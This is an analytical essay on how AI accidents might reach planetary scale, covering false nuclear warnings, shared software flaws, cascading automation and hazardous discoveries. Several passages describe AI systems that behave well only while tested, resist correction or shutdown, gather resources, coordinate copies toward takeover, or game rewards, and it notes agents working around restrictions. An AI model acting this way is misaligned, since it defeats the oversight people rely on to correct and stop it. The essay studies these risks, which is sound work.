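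Their first claim is that AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most of these used statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

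Outside such areas, adoption is also slower than it looks. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly forty years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

Slow adoption would resolve Max Tegmark's worry that the first serious mistake with AI could be too large to learn from. If organisations give AI important work only after it has done minor work well, early mistakes will be minor too.

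The second claim concerns the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to make sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They recommend ordinary engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, shutting it off automatically when a reading passes a set limit, and making its actions reversible.

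They argue that the companies that develop and deploy AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The same pattern holds in aviation, where unsafe products drive customers away.

Narayanan and Kapoor name three exceptions. Competition might be so fierce that companies neglect safety. A company might be so large that its failure causes widespread damage, as when one AI agent controls almost all consumer devices and destroys the data on them. Or a little-known company's system might escape and copy itself. They also leave out military AI. These limits are reasonable for an essay about the economy, but they exclude most of the ways an AI accident could become planetary.

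The essay treats the escaping system as a case of misalignment. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out an impact. But a speculative risk need not be small. The 2 per cent chance was worth the astronomers' time, and nobody yet has equally good measurements for AI.

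Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that badly misread its instructions would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. People would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible. This argument works for clumsy systems, but less well for one that behaves properly only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that better detection can solve.

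They also recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from whatever harm gets past these defences. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments, because a society that depends on one barrier is vulnerable if that barrier fails. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is "no useful reference class". This is consistent with the essay's reliance on earlier technologies. Many technologies have spread slowly through the economy, while hardly any have had the chance to cause a planetary accident.

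### How the essay has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that they are not predicting a limit to what AI can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about the long chain of events between a new capability and its effects. They also separated their economic argument from their safety argument, so a person can agree that AI will change jobs slowly without accepting that controlling it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

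Slow adoption protects people only from systems that have to be adopted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but he thought its dangers did not, because new abilities can surprise even the developers. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and they base their case about misuse on resilience instead. The same seems true of accidents, since a system that escaped its developer's control would not need a hospital or a bank to adopt it either.

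In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that build much better AI systems. He reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply in about two years, while their reliability had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points. He thought that, for now, an AI agent could be general-purpose, automated or used for high-stakes work, but no more than two of these at once. He also said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries.

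Events soon cast doubt on that last remark. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof partly fits Narayanan's view, since he expected AI to be best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that great discoveries were still far off. In August he and Kapoor had published an essay, listed in their *At a glance*, that gave early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

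Williams (2026), a philosopher who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that it will go in a different direction. He notes that AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome that forecasters with excellent records had given a 2.3 per cent chance in a 2022 tournament.

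Williams also cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Task length roughly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows about elevenfold at the faster one. A hospital that tests a system for two years before relying on it will be using something far behind the newest models, which is probably good for its patients, but AI developers use the newest models immediately. The research group METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. The newest systems are therefore already in use where people have the least time to learn from mistakes.

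Other critics object to the comparison itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects will be gradual. Rivers and glaciers both move gradually, but nobody would use glaciers to predict river floods. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison. When machines replaced muscles, people could turn to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if AI took over that work too. This argument is mainly about jobs, but a similar one applies to safety. People have controlled every earlier machine by understanding the situation better than the machine did, and they might not have that advantage over advanced AI.

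### Four differences that could make AI more dangerous

**AI developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their systems.** Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a sceptic of AI catastrophe, points out that the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had well-understood laws to work from. AI developers rely mostly on testing.

Testing can be good enough for AI, as it can be for drugs that nobody fully understands, and it costs far less. Developers can also look inside a model, though they understand only some of what they find. But tests are weak evidence about rare failures. After 10,000 trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows about 300 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that everyday use resembles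 the tests, which was not true for the sepsis tool.

**AI systems pursue goals.** Unlike a reactor, an AI agent that meets an obstacle may try one way round it after another, including ways its users would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Safety barriers designed for random faults may therefore be much weaker than they look. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting past a barrier, a system that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

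Narayanan and Kapoor reply that single-minded agents tend to be useless before they are dangerous. They mention an AI system trained to play a boat-racing game, which went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect such agents to do badly in the real world too. That was a fair description of early agents, but companies want agents that overcome obstacles and are getting better at building them, and the reply applies less to more useful agents.

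**Copies of an AI system share its flaws.** Suppose a thousand people do the same job, and each has a one in a thousand chance of making a serious error on any day. Together they average one error a day. If a thousand copies of one AI system do the job instead, and a shared flaw makes them all fail on one day in a thousand, the average is still one error a day, but all thousand errors happen on the same day, about once every three years. That may be intolerable even if the same number of errors spread over three years would be tolerable.

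Copies also share repairs. Each human driver has to learn from experience, while a company can correct every copy of a driving system overnight. This is an advantage if somebody notices the flaw and the first failure is survivable. Using several different systems would also help, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor want competition between AI companies. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many computers ran it. But rival AI models learn from much of the same text, so they may share more flaws than rival aircraft do.

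**Events may happen too fast for people to react.** In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators responded by improving circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Engineers have long used automatic controls for jobs too quick for people, such as running parts of a nuclear reactor, so speed alone does not make a system uncontrollable.

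A circuit breaker, however, works only if someone knows beforehand which measurement will show trouble, and if stopping is safe. A stock exchange can close for fifteen minutes without hurting anyone, but an electricity grid cannot. But the physical world also slows AI down. Factories take years to build, and Narayanan notes that trials of new medical treatments can take 10 to 15 years. People would probably have time to respond to an accident that required building something new, but they might not if it could happen through machines already in place.

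### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in their philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that protective measures could make an eventual accident worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

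The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They offer the argument as a puzzle and invite anyone who dislikes the conclusion to choose a premise to reject.

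Step 1 is true if the risk never falls. At a constant 1 per cent a year, failure is 63 per cent likely within a century and 99 per cent likely within five centuries. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much, because it depends on fallible people and greater precision is harder to achieve, like hitting ever smaller bullseyes. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if protection is usually ahead, falling behind once is enough for a failure.

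These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will make AI perfectly safe, but they fall short of certainty. The argument can still hold without it. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one ten million. A measure that replaces a certain early failure with a 1 in 100 chance of the late one raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 100,000. The measure would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the late failure were below 1 in 1,000.

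Step 2 is weaker because it bases a judgment of the whole future on the first failure. AI development might continue after a disaster, whereas a climber's first fall ends the climb. In an example Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first successful attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but it is obviously right because the town and the city will be destroyed either way.

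They answer that the AI case is less clear-cut, since an early disaster might frighten people into preventing later ones. The argument therefore depends on whether a smaller catastrophe would stop AI's destructive reach from growing. History suggests that it might slow that growth. Chernobyl set nuclear power back in many countries but did not end it, and Bhopal did not end the manufacture of pesticides. If AI development would likewise continue after a failure that killed 10,000 people, preventing that failure would save those people without much changing the risk of a larger disaster later.

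Step 3 is true of some safety measures and false of others. Chalk only helps the climber go higher, but Cappelen and colleagues concede that she can also grab handles fixed to the rock as she falls. A method that makes an AI system pleasant enough to sell, without making its worst failures less severe, is like chalk, while limiting what the system can reach is more like a handle. The argument is a good reason to ask which kind a proposed measure is, but it does not show that safety work in general is harmful.

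### Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Dangerous technologies have often become less harmful because protection against them improved. Whether this will happen with AI depends partly on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides get more of it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe treat the attacker's chance of success as a function of what each side invests, and examine how it changes as both investments grow.

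In their simple models, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender has to leave gaps. Doubling both armies then gives the attacker more force to send through those gaps. Once the armies are large enough for the defender to cover the whole border, the gaps disappear.

Software is similar, because a program has a limited number of flaws. Suppose it has 20, and an attacker and a defender have the same independent chance of finding each one. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker needs to find one that the defender missed.

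| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, defenders may face a bad period before things improve. When the internet was new, teenagers could bring down major websites. Automated tools have for years found flaws faster than any unaided person, and defenders ended up benefiting, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may upset the balance again for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

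The model's good outcome also requires defenders to repair the flaws they find. If a tenth of known flaws stay open because nobody installs the repair, the attacker gets in 88 per cent of the time, even when both sides find every flaw.

On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency repairs for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Defenders using AI had found the flaws first, but word leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell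 exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of wider damage by then.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers used cheap open models or access to better ones that had been illicitly resold. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

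This fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where growth helps attackers, but it fits the problem of uninstalled repairs even better. If ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the attacks, using more AI to find new flaws would not have solved the victims' main problem. More AI could still help by installing repairs as well as finding them. A few months of evidence cannot show how long attackers will keep the advantage, and the supply of flaws is not fixed, because people and AI systems keep writing new code.

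Defenders get some warning because the models that anyone can download lag behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor put the lag at a few months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts it at six to seven months for hacking. That is plenty of time for a large technology company to repair its systems, but many hospitals take longer.

Biology may be harder to defend than software, because nobody can update everyone's immune system the way they update a program. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took most of a year to reach the public. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put checks on the steps between an idea and a dangerous organism, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The number of steps is limited, so enough investment might cover them. Such checks can stop a terrorist or a careless customer, but they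 would do little to prevent a mistake in a laboratory authorized to handle the organism.

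## How could an accident with advanced AI become planetary in scale?

Most AI accidents should stay small, because a local failure usually can't spread worldwide. An accident could become planetary if an AI system fed an error into something that already has global reach, such as a nuclear arsenal. It could also happen if millions of copies of a system shared a flaw, if automated systems triggered one another, if a system resisted attempts to stop it, or if AI-assisted research made a dangerous discovery that nobody could undo. Present AI could already cause worldwide disruption in some of these ways. Civilizational devastation, in Bostrom's sense, is much harder to cause and would probably take nuclear weapons, a new pathogen or AI systems that could keep people from shutting them down.

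### A wrong warning of nuclear attack

An error by an AI system could be enough to start a nuclear war, because governments have already built the weapons. Suppose a country uses AI to combine data from its satellites and radars. The system mistakes something harmless for an attack and reports it with high confidence. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so the country's leaders have only minutes to decide. Their other sources seem to confirm the attack, but only because the same AI system has processed those too. The leaders launch their own missiles, and the other country retaliates.

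A false report would lead to a nuclear launch only if it looked like a plausible attack, the other checks shared the error, and leaders thought waiting was more dangerous than firing. The false alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995 did no harm partly because somebody found a source that did not confirm the attack. There would be fewer independent sources if every channel passed through one model.

Even a very accurate warning system can mislead people when attacks are rare. Suppose an attack has a one in a million chance of happening on any given day. An AI system always detects an attack, but it also raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. False alarms are then ten times as common as attacks, so only one alarm in eleven is real. An officer who has heard that the system is right 99.999 per cent of the time may wrongly assume that any alarm is almost certainly real.

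AI could still make nuclear war less likely if it replaced warning equipment that raised more false alarms. The danger is that people would trust it more than they should trust a system that has never been tested in a real attack.

The chain would most likely break because a person has to give the order, and leaders have good reason to doubt an unexpected warning. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

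Two years later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding, saying that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

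Both understandings are useful, but requiring a human decision doesn't remove the danger. In the example above, a person makes the decision but relies on a false report. American policy since 2022 partly addresses this problem by also requiring human involvement in the steps that inform the president's decision. But someone who has three minutes to review an AI system's conclusion may not add much protection.

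If the whole chain held, the result could be civilizational devastation, mainly through famine.

### One flaw in millions of copies

The best example of a shared flaw so far is a software failure that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the update hit 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but Microsoft said the effects were wide because many of the affected machines ran critical services, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*.

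CrowdStrike had a program that checked every update before release, but a bug in the program let the faulty update through, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The company had tested this kind of update in March and had since released others without trouble, so it relied on the earlier tests.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to start them one by one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If that took 15 minutes per machine, the whole job would have taken about two million hours, or roughly a thousand years of one person's working time.

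The recovery took only days because thousands of technicians worked at once. More than 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again by 25 July, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports about 99 per cent on 29 July, ten days after the update. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said the outage cost the company $500 million.

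A flaw in an AI model could follow the same course. A company updates a model that thousands of organisations use, its tests miss a fault, and some event later triggers the fault in every copy at about the same time. This would do serious harm only if the copies were doing important work and people couldn't take over quickly.

An AI flaw might also be harder to notice than one that crashes millions of computers. If copies of a model recommended slightly unsafe drug doses, the harm could build up unnoticed for months, much as it did with leaded petrol.

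On the other hand, repair would often be easier. AI companies run their most capable models on their own servers, so they can restore an earlier version without needing access to their customers' computers. They can also release an update to a few users first and check for problems. Companies can't do this with models that people have downloaded, and restoring an earlier version doesn't help much if it has the same flaw. Withdrawing the model altogether would stop the errors, but organisations that depend on it would be unable to work.

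Variety limits the damage too. The faulty update did nothing to computers running Linux or macOS, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

A shared flaw is much more likely to cause worldwide disruption than devastation. To kill more than a billion people, it would have to cut off food, water or electricity across much of the world for months, after people had lost the ability to run these services by hand. That ability may deserve the most attention, because organisations that automate a job have little reason to keep training people to do it.

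### Automated systems that set one another off

Some failures spread without any central update. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. He does not seem to have intended any damage. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to keep it out by making their machines falsely report one, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was often enough to fill machines with copies until they could do almost nothing else.

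The Morris worm infected perhaps 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, though both figures were rough guesses. A friend of Morris's sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Programmers at several universities analyzed the program and had fixes ready within a couple of days.

A quick response is especially important with anything that copies itself. If a program doubles every hour, one copy becomes about 4,000 after twelve hours and nearly 17 million after twenty-four. Taking twice as long to respond therefore means dealing with about 4,000 times as many copies, unless the program runs out of machines it can infect. The Morris worm, for example, could run on only two types of computer.

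Automated systems can also amplify one another's actions without copying themselves, as in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. An investment company used a program to sell about $4 billion of contracts on American share prices. According to the regulators' investigation, the program sold faster when there was more trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Their trades increased the volume, so the program sold even faster.

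American shares lost more than a trillion dollars within minutes, according to *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. They use the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. An automatic five-second pause in one market helped end the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most absurd trades. Economists still disagree about how much one large sale contributed to the crash.

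A simple model shows why such systems can seem stable until they fail. Suppose each automated action provokes *g* further actions on average. If *g* is below 1, a single action leads to 1/(1 − *g*) actions in total, including the first, which is 2 actions when *g* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *g* passes 1, the chain can keep growing until something outside it stops it. People who gradually connect more systems may therefore see only small incidents for years and then a very large one.

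For an AI accident to become planetary in this way, systems in many countries would have to act on one another without approval, *g* would have to exceed 1, and the damage would have to be hard to undo. A missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that accidents in automated warfare could spiral out of control before people can intervene. For example, two countries might let AI systems answer cyberattacks automatically, and each system might classify the other's response as a new attack.

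Unlike the Morris worm, a capable AI model that copies itself needs expensive chips to run. Most of these chips are in data centres, whose owners notice unusual use because they charge for it. A small program could spread through ordinary computers and rent access to a large model, but the company running the model could cut it off. For now, these limits make worldwide disruption far more likely than devastation. The exception is escalation between armed forces, which could end in nuclear war.

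### A system that resists correction

Harm from a misaligned AI system counts as an accident even if the system acts on purpose, just as the owner of a guard dog can truthfully call its bite an accident. That excuse is weaker if the dog has bitten before, and the same is true if developers release a system they have good reason to think is dangerous.

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good performance. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may not match what the developers want. For example, one AI system never finished a boat race because it was collecting points. Second, the system may learn a goal that suits its training but not the situations it meets later. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect apples and avoid monsters in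 a virtual world. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, money, computers and continued operation help with almost any ambitious goal. For example, a system that aimed only to prove theorems could use money to rent more computing power, and it could prove nothing after somebody switched it off. If the thesis is right, a capable system with a harmless-sounding goal might gather resources and resist correction without anyone having designed it to.

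Such a system might not have to be cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, the researcher Holden Karnofsky points out that developing a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using forecasts of both amounts, he estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year on the computers that had trained it, equivalent to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Both forecasts are uncertain. If training took a hundredth as much computing power as he forecast, and running each copy took as much as he forecast, there would be a few million copies instead.

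The copies would then have to obtain computers that their developers could not shut down, for instance by earning money and persuading people to rent servers for them. They would also have to agree on their aims and build up strength without alarming anyone. Karnofsky suggests they might mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution.

Karnofsky's essay is about whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. He assumes that they would want to and would cooperate with each other, so his numbers don't show how likely an attempt is.

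The main argument against this scenario is that the goals AI systems actually have may not lead them to seek power. Bales and colleagues note that developers' choices, training data and technical limits will shape these goals. Even if most conceivable goals gave a system reasons to seek power, the goals of a system trained to answer customers' questions might not. Some researchers also think that developers can build very capable AI without lasting goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor.

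A system with dangerous goals would also have to get through a period when people could still stop it. One clumsy attempt to copy itself might reveal its goals, and people would have other AI systems to help them look for further attempts. This is probably the strongest reason to expect such an accident to stay below planetary scale, though it is weaker if the other systems come from the same developer and share the same flaw.

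These objections make the scenario less likely, but they don't rule it out. Some AI agents have already worked around restrictions, with limited harm so far. If a system gained enough resources to resist everyone's efforts to stop it, the harm it could do would have no obvious limit and could include human extinction.

### Research that uncovers a hazard

AI could also contribute to a disaster while doing exactly what its users want. It might help researchers make something whose danger they don't recognise, or help them discover something dangerous that they can't keep secret.

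In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but natural life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that few natural enemies could attack it. If it escaped, it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

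Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The scientists thought making one would take at least ten years, and some of them had worked towards it before they understood the danger. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough usable food in nature to spread far.

Mirror bacteria could cause a planetary accident only if somebody made them despite the warning, containment failed, and the organism thrived outside the laboratory. AI could make them easier to create and allow it to happen sooner. But faster research could also reveal the danger earlier, and in this case people recognised it long before anyone could build the organism.

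The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from AI development. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 of its employees to produce the estimate, which covers well-defined tasks. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

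The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

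Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how well researchers' methods use that power. If each had contributed one unit of progress and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to contribute three units for the total to rise from two to four.

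Better methods depend in turn on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress grows with the square root of the work, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her guess to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

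Safety checks could fall behind when AI speeds up research. If researchers do ten months' work in one month, a safety review that takes a month is ten months of work out of date when it is finished. The speedup may be smaller in biology, because cells still take time to grow.

AI has also recently uncovered a hazard outside biology. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that internet security partly depends on. These flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed, and people can avoid them only by switching to methods that use different mathematics.

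The two companies told the US government about the discovery, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also brought forward the date for switching their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They do not think the public is in immediate danger, and the newer standards the government recommends do not have these weaknesses.

That is reassuring about these two companies, but they found the weaknesses separately, which suggests others could too. An accident could happen before most organisations have switched if someone leaked the methods or a model used them during an unrelated task.

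Broken cryptography could disrupt banking and communications around the world, though it would not kill people directly. A self-replicating organism could kill people directly, and the worst might devastate civilization. In both cases, the best protection is for the discoverers to recognise the hazard early and hold back until a defence is ready.

### One decisive failure, or many small ones

So far each accident has had one main cause. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls a catastrophe "decisive" if an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it, and "accumulative" if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

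Her example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack using AI then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts official information enough to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

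An attack triggers the blackout in this story, so the story as a whole isn't an accident. But a shared flaw in the software that runs power grids could cause the same blackout without anyone intending it. The failures would also have to be connected to count as one accident.

Damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it. Suppose each disruption takes two years to repair and people can repair only one at a time. If disruptions come every three years, society recovers fully between them. If they come every year, ten years of disruptions leave ten years of repairs. After the CrowdStrike update, nearly all the computers were working again in ten days, so outages like that would have to come very often for their damage to accumulate. Lost trust and lost skills take much longer to rebuild, so they are the more worrying part of Kasirzadeh's scenario.

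One objection is that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But connections also let undamaged regions help damaged ones, and the world economy did not collapse in 2020. Karnofsky thinks civilization is fairly robust, since it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. The accumulative story is a good reason to watch for unrepaired damage, but it would come true only if a great many things went wrong together.

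Critch and Russell describe a slower scenario with no single triggering event. Companies automate their management one after another because those that don't can't compete. In time, automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies trade mostly with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. These companies use up farmland and drinking water, and by the time people agree that this is harmful, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

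Governments could tax or close such companies long before that point, and the owners might support this because they would need food and water too. *TASRA* compares the difficulty of doing so to that of regulating the fossil fuel industry, which people also built and now struggle to shut down. If AI followed that pattern, the harm would begin as an accident and become an externality once people understood it.

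### Which accidents could happen with present AI?

| Kind of accident | Could present AI cause it? | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| False warning of nuclear attack | Yes, if governments rely on AI for warnings | Civilizational devastation |
| Flaw in many copies | Yes | Worldwide disruption |
| Systems that set one another off | Yes | Worldwide disruption, or nuclear war if armed forces escalate |
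| Misaligned system that resists correction | Probably not on a planetary scale | Human extinction |
| Hazard found through research | Already in cryptography, less clearly in biology | Civilizational devastation from a new organism |
| Many smaller failures | Partly, but only if repairs keep falling behind | Gradual collapse |

Present AI could cause the first three kinds of accident, but only if it is connected to something else people have built. Even quite simple software in a warning system could cause an accident if leaders act on its warnings, and the CrowdStrike update did its damage without any intelligence. Nearly all the destructive reach in these cases comes from the missiles, power grids and hospitals that depend on the software.

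A misaligned system, by contrast, would have to gain resources before it could cause harm on a planetary scale. This kind of accident therefore depends most on further progress in AI, and faster AI research would bring it closer. Better AI could also make a dangerous discovery in biology more likely, but people would still have to build the organism and let it escape.

In nearly all these accidents, the harm has to grow faster than people can respond. A failure also spreads more easily if it blocks its own repair. The Morris worm delayed the message that explained how to stop it, and many of the computers crashed by CrowdStrike's update could not download the correction. A misaligned system might block repairs on purpose. The most useful safeguards are therefore those that still work when the main system does not, such as a separate way to send instructions or a power grid that staff can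 run by hand. They would help against several kinds of accident, even if nobody had predicted the cause.

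## How large have AI accidents been so far, and what do forecasters expect?

No known AI accident has come close to planetary scale. The deadliest failures of automated systems have killed hundreds of people, or thousands if one disputed case counts. In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, but they did little lasting damage. Good general forecasters and AI specialists differ by a factor of five or more on how likely a catastrophe is, and few of the questions they were asked separate accidents from deliberate attacks.

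### What incident databases count

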